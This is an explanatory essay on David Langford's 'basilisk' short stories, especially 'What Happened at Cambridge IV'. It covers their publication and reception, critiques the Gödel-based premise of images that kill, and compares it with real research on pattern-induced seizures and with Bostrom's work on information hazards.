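# David Langford's "What Happened at Cambridge IV" and the computed image that kills

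## What is "What Happened at Cambridge IV", and how does it fit with Langford's other basilisk stories?

"What Happened at Cambridge IV" is a science fiction short story by the British writer David Langford. It appeared in November 1990 and is the second of his four stories about basilisks, images that kill or harm the people who look at them. The name comes from a mythical reptile with a deadly gaze. The story tells how the mathematician Vernon Berryman makes the first such image at Cambridge IV, a fictional supercomputer facility. His method is the Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, or BLIT. Characters in the series also use "BLIT" for the images, and it is the title of the first story, from 1988.

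By his own account, Langford took a physics degree at Oxford in 1974 and worked from 1975 to 1980 as a weapons physicist at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston. He drew on those years for a farcical novel, *The Leaky Establishment* (1984), and has since made his living as a freelance author, critic and editor. Gary Dalkin, who reviewed his collected stories for the magazine *Vector*, found satire of institutions "never far away" in them. He added that Langford worries about new technology because he knows how flawed human beings are, not because he dislikes the new. Both observations fit "What Happened at Cambridge IV", in which the deputy director of an undercover government laboratory explains how he responded to the constant threat of budget cuts. Despite its name, the laboratory is nearer the Thames Valley than Cambridge, which puts it in Aldermaston's part of England.

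The story first came out in *Digital Dreams*, an anthology about computers and artificial intelligence that David V. Barrett edited for the London publisher New English Library. Fantastic Fiction lists Pratchett, Gaiman and Wynne Jones among the other contributors. The *Langford Bibliography* shows no reprint for the next thirteen years. In January 2004 the American imprint Cosmos Books published *Different Kinds of Darkness*, a collection of 36 of Langford's stories, excluding the parodies. Its last section, headed "Basilisks", contains the four stories in order of publication. Langford's small press, Ansible Editions, issued an ebook of the collection in May 2015 with six more stories.

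The other three basilisk stories have been much easier to find. "BLIT" appeared in an *Interzone* anthology in 1989 and later on the website Infinity Plus, where anyone can read it. "Different Kinds of Darkness", the story that gave the collection its title, appeared in a year's-best volume, in the British monthly *Prospect* in shortened form as "The Shudder Club", and in the online magazine *Lightspeed* in 2012. Langford's page of links to his online writing lists "BLIT", "comp.basilisk FAQ" and "Different Kinds of Darkness", but not "What Happened at Cambridge IV". To read that story, one needs the collection or Barrett's anthology.

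### The four stories

"BLIT" appeared in the September/October 1988 issue of *Interzone*, a British science fiction magazine. In *Author Spotlight*, a 2012 interview with Andrew Liptak, Langford said he had had the idea since reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on logic and the mind, which made him wonder about images that human eyesight could not process. The story's main character, Robbo, is a terrorist who sprays one of these images, the Parrot, through a stencil onto walls in a mostly Asian district. He wears goggles that break up his view so that he never sees the whole picture. The police catch him at the door of a gay pub, and four of them die from looking at the stencil.

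Their colleagues then find they have almost nothing to charge him with. No law covers this kind of attack, and nobody can confirm what the stencil is without killing whoever looks at it. Robbo expects to get away with a fine for graffiti. But he has seen the Parrot in distorted pieces many times through his goggles, and alone in a cell he dies when he cannot stop his mind from putting the pieces together.

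Langford separates the episodes with extracts from an official document classified "SECRET * BASILISK". The reader learns from them that the Parrot was the earliest BLIT, that Berryman worked with a C. M. Turner at the Cambridge IV facility, and that the facility later had a security breach. Langford does not say in the 1988 story what the breach was.

"What Happened at Cambridge IV" fills that gap, so it comes second in publication order but first in the chronology of events. In the interview with Liptak, Langford described it in passing as the story of the fictional research that led to the first basilisk image. It is a confession in the form of a suicide note, in which the unnamed deputy director explains Berryman's work and how copies of the image left the building. Readers of "BLIT" already knew where this was heading, since they had seen the Parrot on the walls and Robbo dead in his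 cell, but that story had not identified anyone responsible for the Parrot's existence.

The third piece, "comp.basilisk FAQ", appeared nine years later, on 2 December 1999, in "Futures", the science journal *Nature*'s slot for very short science fiction. It imitates the lists of frequently asked questions that regular members of Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, posted for newcomers. The group in this case discusses basilisks. The piece has no characters or plot, only ten questions with brisk, slightly weary answers, and readers have to piece the world together from what the members take for granted. In the revised text from 2006, that includes a web with almost no pictures, because displaying one requires a government licence. By this point, people ask whether the incident at Cambridge IV is an urban legend.

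"Different Kinds of Darkness" came out a month later, in the January 2000 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, and won the 2001 Hugo Award for best short story. In Lightspeed's reprint, the story opens in a school where it is always dark outside the windows. No torch lights up this darkness, but teachers can spot a child hiding in it and the bus driver seems to see through the windscreen. A group of pupils who call themselves the Shudder Club meet in a storeroom to stare at a swirling black-and-white pattern that one of them, Khalid, found in the school photocopier. The pattern makes them shake, and they compete to see who can bear it longest. Khalid lasts twenty seconds, while Jonathan, the main character, manages ten and a half.

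The club breaks up after a new boy, a borderline epileptic, has a fit at his initiation. The principal explains that the picture is a lesser basilisk called the Trembler, which some countries put on big posters for riot control and which she shows to school-leavers for two seconds under medical supervision. Jonathan immediately works out that all the children have chips in their optic nerves that black out any place where a basilisk might be waiting, and that the school also uses the chips to keep them out of certain corridors. Khalid objects that this is control as well as protection, but the principal ignores him. Langford leaves the reader to notice that the situation is circular, since the chips are meant to protect the children from terrorists with basilisks who, as far as the children can tell, are attacking because of the chips.

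That afternoon someone pins the Parrot to the school's side door. The caretaker glances at it and dies. Jonathan grabs the sheet and crumples it, but sees the image as he does so, and wakes up in the sickroom. His repeated short looks at the Trembler have apparently worked as a kind of vaccination. No adult had thought of this, and his maths teacher admits that none would have dared to try it. As a reward the school has his chip reprogrammed, and he sees a real sunset for the first time. Of the four stories, only this one offers some hope of a defence other than not looking.

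All of the stories mention Berryman, but only the 1990 one has a narrator who worked beside him. That narrator is writing his own suicide note, so he is hardly a neutral witness. In "BLIT" Berryman is a name in a secret file, and in the FAQ he is the subject of rumour. In "Different Kinds of Darkness" the maths teacher, who knew him slightly, tells a class about him to get through a lesson.

In his blog review of the collection, *March Books 6) Different Kinds of Darkness* (From the Heart of Europe), Nicholas Whyte admired how Langford had taken one idea and "riffed it four different ways". He labelled "BLIT" a police procedural, "What Happened at Cambridge IV" academic politics, the FAQ a Usenet document and "Different Kinds of Darkness" a schoolboy yarn. The labels are rough, since "BLIT" follows the criminal rather than the police, and Cambridge IV answers to Whitehall, the British civil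 service, rather than to a university. But "academic politics" does capture what is odd about the second story, because Langford's origin story for a weapon that could empty a city street centres on a manager worrying about his funding.

### Reception and borrowings

Critics have mostly treated the four stories as a set. Whyte called the sequence the "crowning glory" of the collection. John Toon, on Infinity Plus in August 2004, found it interesting to follow a remarkable idea as it developed through the quartet, and Paul Di Filippo, in the March 2005 issue of *Asimov's*, wrote that everyone "from Sterling to Egan" had hailed the stories. Toon's and Di Filippo's remarks come from extracts on Langford's own page for the collection, which is unlikely to include unfavourable ones. The page also quotes praise for individual stories. John Clute said "BLIT" "gives off a steely medusoid glare",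 Nick Gevers calls the FAQ "an agreeably savage vignette", and several reviewers commend "Different Kinds of Darkness", but the page has nothing on "What Happened at Cambridge IV". *Interzone* had reviewed Barrett's anthology in issue 45, in March 1991, and Author Wars' entry for *Digital Dreams* credits that review to Neil Jones and Neil McIntosh.

Ordinary readers have said a little more. Most Goodreads comments on *Different Kinds of Darkness* discuss only the title story, often because the reviewer had heard the actor LeVar Burton read it on his podcast. In March 2026, one reader who rated the three sequels separately gave "What Happened at Cambridge IV" five stars, the Hugo-winning title story four, and the FAQ two because it "really doesn't add much". Another, in July 2025, preferred "BLIT", which the reader says Langford wrote in a single frantic sitting, and found powerful allusions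 to AIDS in the series, whose first story dates from near the height of the epidemic in Britain. Two readers are too few for a consensus, but their comments suggest that the lack of notices for the 1990 story may have more to do with how few people have come across it than with how good it is.

Other novelists picked up the idea early and named it after Langford, who collected the first examples in his essay *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character who thinks spies may be watching her terminal tries to scare them off by typing that she is about to display the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk". The heroine of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) takes precautions against the "Langford visual hack", though she believes it is a centuries-old joke that wastes everyone's time and wonders what kind of twisted mind starts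 these things. Langford responded that he hoped she was right and the hack was impossible. Charles Stross wrote of "Langford fractals" in a story that later became part of *Accelerando* (2005), and of a "Langford Death Parrot" in *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010).

All of this seems to go back to "BLIT" and not to its sequel. On his page of links, Langford names that story as the one behind the phrases in Egan, MacLeod and Stross, and he told Liptak much the same. Elsewhere he has been less specific. The essay credits "Blit" (his usual spelling) "and its successors" with touching a nerve among other writers, and SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* says that "Blit" and related stories "proved mildly influential in sf circles". That verdict is Langford's own, since the entry carries his initials and he told Liptak that Clute had urged him to write it.

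The dates leave some doubt, because "BLIT" and "What Happened at Cambridge IV" were the only basilisk stories in print when Egan and MacLeod published their novels, and either writer could have read both. But the fractals, the Parrot and the word "basilisk" are all in "BLIT", which appeared in 1988, and none of the phrases Egan, MacLeod or Stross used refers to the laboratory, Berryman or the man who wrote the confession.

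## How is a computed image supposed to stop a brain?

Langford's fullest explanation of the idea that Egan, MacLeod and Stross borrowed is in "comp.basilisk FAQ". In the text on his website, Ansible, the newsgroup's regulars first say they mustn't explain how a basilisk works, then summarise an article that the fictional Berryman wrote for *New Scientist* in 2001. Berryman pictured the human mind as a formal, deterministic computing system, which handles all input by fixed rules. He used "a variant of Gödel's Theorem" to argue that some thoughts will crash such a system because it is physically or logically incapable of thinking them. His algorithms turn one of these thoughts into a picture. The optic nerves "can't help but accept" the picture, so the thought enters the brain and stops it.

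The maths teacher in "Different Kinds of Darkness", which Lightspeed reprinted, gives his class a shorter explanation. He tells them that Gödel and Turing showed mathematics is "booby-trapped", since every computer has problems that will "crash it and stop it dead". Berryman wondered whether the brain also has such problems, found one, and made it "a problem you can't ignore".

Langford had been less definite in "BLIT" (1988), where a secret report offers two theories. Either the images contain "Gödelian 'spoilers'", programs that the human brain cannot safely run, or the sight of them makes the brain produce poisons, "memotoxins". The question stays open because the researchers who might have settled it died. In "What Happened at Cambridge IV", Berryman starts with images that compel the brain's attention and moves on to reproducing the "electromagnetic signature of death", which sounds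 more like physiology than logic.

Still, Langford kept coming back to the Gödel version. Explaining where he got it, he told Liptak that Hofstadter's favourite analogy for the effect of Gödel's theorem on mathematics is a recording that nobody can play, because its resonances destroy the player. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a tortoise brings a crab a record that shakes the crab's phonograph to pieces. When the crab buys a better phonograph, the tortoise makes a new record to destroy that one.

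Langford also drew on his reading about the flaws of pattern-recognition software, which identifies things in images. In his column on Ansible he pointed out that human sight also depends on a "fantastic amount of processing", since the image on the retina is not very good. So he imagined a picture that acts as a Trojan Horse, seeming harmless until it is inside the brain, where it crashes pattern recognition and then everything else.

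### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, with a mechanical way to check each step. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel published a proof that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute some statements in its own language.

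His proof also shows how to construct such a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure can find one from a specification of the system. This is the soundest part of Berryman's idea. If a brain were a consistent system of the right kind, and somebody had its full specification, a supercomputer could print a sentence that the brain would never prove.

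Some programs finish and others run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no tester can tell, for every program, which kind it is. Strachey (1965), a computer scientist at Churchill College, Cambridge, gave a very short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had once explained a proof to him in a railway carriage, but he had promptly forgotten the details.

Suppose that someone has written the tester, T, which returns "true" if a program will stop and "false" if it will not. We can then write a program P that runs T on P itself and does the opposite of what T returns. If T returns "true", P goes into an endless loop, and if T returns "false", P stops. T is wrong about P either way, so no tester can be right about every program.

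P is a program of a couple of lines that either loops or finishes, and neither outcome damages the computer. The example shows only that T cannot exist. The teacher's "crash it and stop it dead" describes this loosely, though he is an old man trying to hold a class's attention.

### Where the argument fails

An undecidable sentence does no harm to the system whose language contains it. The system still proves everything it proved before, and mathematicians who want the sentence can add it as a new axiom. The enlarged system will have an undecidable sentence of its own, and so on without end. A contradiction does wreck a formal system, because every statement then becomes provable, true or false, but Gödel's theorem is about systems that have no contradictions.

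The theorem does not cover every formal system either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several that are complete, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry. The theorem may well apply to a person who can add and multiply. But a basilisk acts on the brain through sight, and it is far from obvious that recognising shapes requires the kind of arithmetic that Gödel's theorem needs.

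An endless computation is no more lethal. A looping program keeps its computer busy, but something outside the loop can interrupt it, as when a user closes a frozen window. A person caught by a pattern could presumably interrupt it by blinking. Even if all thought froze at once, that would not explain why the caretaker in "Different Kinds of Darkness" is dead before he hits the ground, since the heart and lungs work without thought.

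Berryman's idea also assumes that a mind is a formal system. Philosophers have more often used Gödel's theorem to argue the reverse. J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, held that people can see the truth of sentences that a given machine cannot prove, so minds are not machines. This argument is widely thought to fail, because people would first have to know that the machine's system is consistent, and they often can't. Its failure doesn't prove that minds are machines, though. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody can ever solve. If the mind is a machine, as Berryman needs it to be, Gödel's conclusion implies only that some problems are unsolvable, and unsolvable problems don't kill the mathematicians who work on them.

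Berryman would also need to know which machine the brain is. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person may be a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, without being able to find out which one. An outsider with good enough instruments might do better. But a formal system's axioms are fixed, whereas brains differ from one another and change as they learn, so Berryman's specification would be out of date by the time his supercomputer had finished processing it.

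Hofstadter's tortoise has to cut a new record to break each phonograph, which makes this worse for Berryman. By the same logic each brain should need its own basilisk, but the same Parrot kills policemen, caretakers and television audiences. Langford seems to have seen the difficulty. According to the FAQ on Ansible, a basilisk numbered B-756 kills some people only when they see it directly and others only when they see it in a mirror, depending on which half of their brain is dominant. Jonathan survives the Parrot after practising on a weaker image. His friends debate whether a boy who is good at maths will last longer because of how his brain is built, or a shorter time because the picture is "coming on his own wavelength".

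But the FAQ also describes two families of basilisks in the Mandelbrot set, a fractal generated by a very short formula that has nothing to do with brains. If killer images occur there, nobody needs a brain's specification to make one, and little remains of the link with Gödel's construction.

None of the characters explains how a sentence becomes a picture. Students read undecidable sentences in logic textbooks and come to no harm, so the technique must somehow make seeing the image trigger a process that a reader can choose not to carry out. This part of Langford's idea is more plausible, because much of vision is involuntary. People who can read a language cannot look at a word in it and see only shapes. But when people see something they can't make sense of, the normal result is an illusion or a puzzle. M. C. Escher, whose name is in Hofstadter's title, drew staircases and waterfalls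 that no solid object could match, and people look at them without harm.

### Patterns that do cause seizures

The best evidence for the premise comes from medicine. Wikipedia's *Motif of harmful sensation*, a deleted article that Langford recommended to Liptak, called the harmful sight "largely imaginary" but gave one real example, seizures from strobe lights. People with photosensitive epilepsy most often react to lights that flash 10 to 30 times a second (Kasteleijn‐Nolst Trenité and Löscher, 2025, *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials*).

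A basilisk stencilled on a wall doesn't flash, so evidence about still images matters more here than evidence about flicker. Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, report that about 5% of epilepsy patients are prone to seizures from flicker, and that many patients are also at risk from repetitive patterns, particularly stripes. The risk grows with the brightness, contrast and size of the pattern. It is highest for even stripes at about three light-dark pairs per degree of vision (a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). A striped poster is therefore more dangerous from some distances than from others, a limitation that Langford's terrorists don't face.

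Hibbard and colleagues propose an explanation surprisingly close to Langford's. Human vision is efficient at processing natural scenes, in which contrast falls off regularly as the detail gets finer. Stripes break that regularity, and the visual cortex responds with a great deal of activity. Patterns that set off seizures in some people give others migraines or discomfort. How far an image departs from the regularity of natural scenes predicts nearly half the variation in how uncomfortable people find photographs, paintings and random noise.

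This calculation on a picture partly predicts how badly people will react to it, and is probably the closest anyone has come to the Berryman technique. It also gives some substance to the invented report in "BLIT", which describes the images as data incompatible with the brain's internal representation. But stripes are about the simplest pattern there is and contain no hidden thought, so the harm comes from overstimulation and has nothing to do with logic.

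They also affect very few people. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Visually sensitive seizures*, estimated that flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to one person in 4,000, possibly more, while *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* gives a lifetime figure of about one in 10,000 for photosensitive epilepsy. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 Japanese children had seizures in the best-known incident, a 1997 *Pokémon* broadcast, though the old Wikipedia article noted that later estimates were much lower. A basilisk that worked like this would have no effect on nearly everyone who saw it, and most of the people it did affect would recover.

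Langford knew about the condition and used it. The Trembler, which gives a pupil a fit in "Different Kinds of Darkness", is "like one of those old Op Art designs", so it looks much more like the real danger than the bird-shaped Parrot does. The boy is also about the right age, as Kasteleijn‐Nolst Trenité and Löscher found that abnormal brain responses to flashing light are most common between 10 and 20. They describe the trait as highly heritable and the visual cortex of these patients as overexcitable, but say the mechanisms are "largely unknown". Langford departs from medicine by having the Trembler bring down whole crowds of adults who don't have the trait.

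Doctors provoke these responses by flashing lights at patients to test whether a new drug suppresses the abnormal brain activity. With care, they can do this without causing convulsions. In one early trial, the drug sodium valproate reduced or abolished the response in 39 of 50 patients.

The FAQ's picture licences have a mild real counterpart. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, an expert consensus for the Epilepsy Foundation, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) advise makers of games, films and web videos to avoid bright patterns that flash 10 to 20 times a second, and stripes, moving or still, of roughly one to eight pairs per degree of visual angle. They also warn architects about stripes, and note that some governments require checks on media that might provoke seizures.

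### Earlier deadly ideas, and MacLeod's objection

Langford has always acknowledged that other writers wrote about lethal information before he did. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent cloud of gas willingly shares its knowledge with scientists on Earth, and the sheer quantity kills them. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), a signal blocks eavesdroppers on interstellar communications. It starts as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and, as Langford describes it in SF Encyclopedia, builds up to concepts that destroy any mind intelligent enough to follow them, while viewers who get lost early on are unharmed.

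A single glance at the basilisk kills, whether or not the viewer understands it, so a caretaker dies as readily as a mathematician. This makes it a far more practical weapon than Anthony's signal, which would be useless against a crowd that had not studied logic. It also makes the basilisk harder to believe in, because Langford's victims only have to see a picture, while Anthony's have to think the fatal thought. The basilisk's plausibility therefore depends entirely on the step from thought to image, which nobody in the stories explains.

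Langford himself recalled in the Ansible column that Hofstadter and the pattern-recognition software "came together in a blaze of implausibility". He also quoted MacLeod's heroine, who calls the old joke "a viral meme in its own right" that goes on wasting people's time because they keep taking precautions in case anything a person can imagine turns out to be possible.

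## What happened at the facility, and was it an accident?

The deputy director who narrates "What Happened at Cambridge IV" is in love with Vernon Berryman. He resorts to a series of schemes to keep Whitehall paying for Berryman's work on attention-compelling images. In one, he fakes an act of sabotage, because a laboratory seems more important if somebody wants to wreck it.

During this performance the fire-prevention system seals off a room with Ceri Turner inside, and she dies. Turner is an American neurophysiologist, the "C. M. Turner" of the secret report in "BLIT". The narrator, whose account is the only one readers have, says he didn't mean to kill her, but he also dismisses her as feckless and no intellectual.

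Turner had been measuring her own unconscious neural activity when the room closed. Her recordings inspire Berryman's turn from attention to the signature of death, and eventually he reproduces it. The department could not afford the "scrambler glasses" that would have protected him, and he dies slumped in his chair. (Robbo's goggles in "BLIT" do much the same job.)

By now the narrator has lost his mind, and he decides to join Berryman. Before he looks at the screen himself, he picks several targets and decoys from a security watchlist and posts them disks containing the image data. He hopes to start a terrorist movement.

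### What people say later

The regulars of comp.basilisk know hardly any of this. In the FAQ on Ansible, they answer the urban-legend question by saying that the authorities have classified almost everything about the incident as "highly undesirable knowledge". People generally believe that Berryman and most of the staff died, and that copies of the Parrot then "leaked out". The regulars don't mention a deputy director, a staged sabotage or any disks.

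Mr Whitcutt, the maths teacher in "Different Kinds of Darkness", knew Berryman slightly and gives a shorter, tidier version. In the Lightspeed text, he dates Berryman's search for a brain-crashing problem to "right at the end of the twentieth century". When a pupil asks whether Berryman looked at his own pattern, Whitcutt can only repeat hearsay. "The story is that he did," he says, by accident, and it killed him.

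The two versions give different death tolls. The confession accounts for Turner, Berryman and the narrator, who is about to die, which is far short of most of the staff. But the confession is a suicide note, so it can't include any later deaths. If the screen was still on, anyone who came to see what was wrong would also have been in danger. That would reconcile the two versions, though it is a guess.

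Turner's part shrinks with each retelling. In the confession, she is a neurophysiologist whose recordings of her own brain give Berryman his new direction. In the FAQ, she is the second author of a paper. Whitcutt doesn't mention her and attributes the whole disaster to a mathematician "working in the purest and most abstract of all the sciences", a description that doesn't fit her recordings.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. According to the FAQ on Ansible, Berryman and Turner published "On Thinkable Forms, with notes towards a Logical Imaging Technique" in *Nature* in 2001, the year of Berryman's *New Scientist* article. Whitcutt's date can just about fit if Berryman had the idea in 1999 or 2000 and took about a year to write it up.

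Turner's death is harder to fit in. "Notes towards" a technique suggests one that did not work yet, so the paper probably came before the Parrot. If Turner was alive to help write it, it also came before her death. But in the confession Berryman turns to the lethal idea only after he has her recordings, while in *New Scientist* he is writing about thoughts that crash the mind. Either he had the idea while he was still supposed to be working on attention, or an undercover laboratory let him describe it in a popular magazine after a colleague had died on the premises. Langford published the two pieces nine years apart and may not have minded whether they agreed.

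### Was it an accident?

Turner's death is the best reason for calling the Parrot a by-product. Nobody planned her death, and the narrator only wanted to protect a budget. But Berryman then chose to reproduce what was in her recordings, which were not themselves a basilisk, and kept trying until he succeeded. In Whitcutt's version, too, he was searching for a problem that would crash the brain. Neither version supports the idea that he produced a deadly picture by accident while working on something harmless.

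One could still argue that Berryman wanted to copy the pattern of a death without expecting it to kill anyone, much as a doctor can print the trace of a failing heart. But the department couldn't afford scrambler glasses, which suggests it had at least some idea of what the glasses would protect people from.

Berryman's own exposure looks unintended, whereas the narrator looks at the image on purpose. Whitcutt calls Berryman's exposure an accident, and nothing in the confession suggests that he wanted to die. But the accident was very foreseeable, because he was trying to make an image of death and had nothing to shield his eyes when he succeeded.

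The Parrot's escape was deliberate, if the narrator is telling the truth. The secret report in "BLIT" mentions a security breach and the newsgroup's regulars talk of a leak, but a careless employee could have caused either as easily as a malicious one. Only the confession describes a person with a motive and a stack of disks.

He is a poor witness because he is infatuated, deranged and about to kill himself. But he was there, and he admits to things nobody has accused him of. Although he could be exaggerating his own importance, somebody did get the Parrot out of the building, and in the other stories terrorists are using it, as he hoped.

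The supercomputer does the calculating, but none of the accounts gives it a mind or a purpose, even though the report in "BLIT" describes Berryman as an AI researcher. The regulars on Ansible define Berryman's technique as a system of "math-to-visual algorithms", and Whitcutt calls it very advanced mathematics. In the confession, the deputy director does all the scheming.

"BLIT" describes a case much closer to a pure accident. According to the secret report, a popular magazine encouraged its readers to generate a pattern called the Fractal Star on their computers. When people zoomed in on certain areas, they found images with the same effects as Berryman's, with catastrophic results. The readers were playing with a pretty pattern and had no laboratory or recordings of anyone's death, and the magazine had published the instructions without knowing what the pattern contained.

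### What secrecy could still protect

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished the danger of specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from the danger of a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

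Berryman left behind the general idea that a picture can crash a mind, a method for computing such pictures, and one finished example, the Parrot. Bostrom would presumably count both the method and the Parrot as data, but they need very different precautions.

By 2001 it was far too late to keep the idea secret. The regulars on Ansible point out that science fiction writers had been writing about unthinkable information for decades. Besides Hoyle and Anthony, they mention the "black ice" in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), software that attacks hackers' minds in retaliation, but only through a direct neural connection. They also call J. B. Priestley's *The Shapes of Sleep* (1962) a "remarkable near-miss". Priestley imagined advertisers using shapes that compel people to feel particular emotions, which is close to what Berryman was working on before Turner died.

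None of these novels, which only imagined a lethal picture, started an arms race. The deaths at Cambridge IV showed that such a picture was possible, and Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to copy it. This gives the authorities a better reason than embarrassment for hushing up the deaths.

The method was more realistic to protect, but the authorities did it badly. They suppressed and classified the *Nature* paper only after it had been published. Libraries all over the world receive *Nature*, so withdrawing a paper from it would also show people which paper to look for. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher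 tried to ban it.

In any case, other people were already working on Berryman's speculations. In the FAQ, the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore soon generates the second basilisk, B-2, and MIT produces B-3, "disastrously". The regulars don't explain the disaster. They mention a B-756, so there have been hundreds more if the numbers run in order. The newsgroup has a moderated offshoot that carries only urgent warnings and identifications of new forms.

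Bostrom also describes how military research can arm the other side. A country invents a weapon, the design is stolen or leaks, the enemy copies it, and "we battle our own inventions". He argues that a country with a comfortable lead may do better to slow down, because it can't keep its discoveries secret for long and may only be hurrying everyone towards more destructive wars. No enemy of Britain had basilisks until a British laboratory made the first one. On this reasoning, the cuts that the deputy director fought were sound defence policy, although he himself made sure that the weapon got out.

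Secrecy is least useful against the finished image. Someone who steals a pathogen's genetic sequence still has to build the pathogen, but a terrorist with the Parrot needs only a photocopier or a stencil and doesn't have to understand the image. The Parrot's danger depends entirely on how it is presented. The data can go through the post on a disk without harming the postman, and people can look at the picture safely if it is blurred enough.

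Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for risks that come from how information is presented, though he was thinking of vivid descriptions that stir up feelings dry prose would not. In a remark on addictive entertainment, he adds that information presented to the senses in certain ways can act on people like a drug. The Parrot, an image that kills, is about as extreme an example of both ideas as possible.

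The governments in the FAQ have largely stopped trying to hide the Parrot and now try to stop people from displaying images. Many countries have a mandatory death penalty for posting image files to newsgroups. Anyone who puts more than plain text on a website or in an email without a licence can expect to lose their account, and the newsgroup's regulars miss television.

Whitcutt describes the sort of event such rules are meant to prevent. In his account at Lightspeed, an activist called Tee Zero broke into a BBC studio and held the Parrot up to the cameras during a live broadcast, and millions died. A ban on pictures can't get rid of the Parrot or stop a man with a spray can from painting it, but it limits how many people can see it at once.

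The FAQ keeps one secret that may still be worth keeping, the location of the Mandelbrot set's two families of basilisks. The regulars on Ansible say that the families are at symmetrical positions and visible under extreme magnification, then add, "No, we're not telling you where." These details already help a searcher, who now knows that there is something to find and has to search only half of the set, because its lower half is a mirror image of its upper half.

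Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, meaning that pointing to an especially potent possibility adds to the risk even when the information is already public. Anyone can compute the Mandelbrot set, and only the location of the lethal image is missing. But the area to search at extreme magnification is enormous, and a person searching by eye would die on finding the image.

Christopher Cherniak based a story on that last difficulty ten years before "BLIT". In "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), which Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted in their anthology *The Mind's I*, a "Riddle" puts people into comas. Langford explains in SF Encyclopedia that nobody can isolate the Riddle from the data that contains it, because identifying it is always fatal. The tentative explanation is that it is "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine", an input that a mind cannot safely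 process.

Nobody could cut a stencil of the Riddle, because anyone who worked out which part to copy would succumb to it. A censor could not remove it for the same reason, and would have to lock up all the data, including anything harmless or useful. The Parrot has a number, a nickname and a recognisable outline, so an anti-terrorist squad can find a copy and destroy it, and a terrorist can choose it from among hundreds of others and spray it on a wall.
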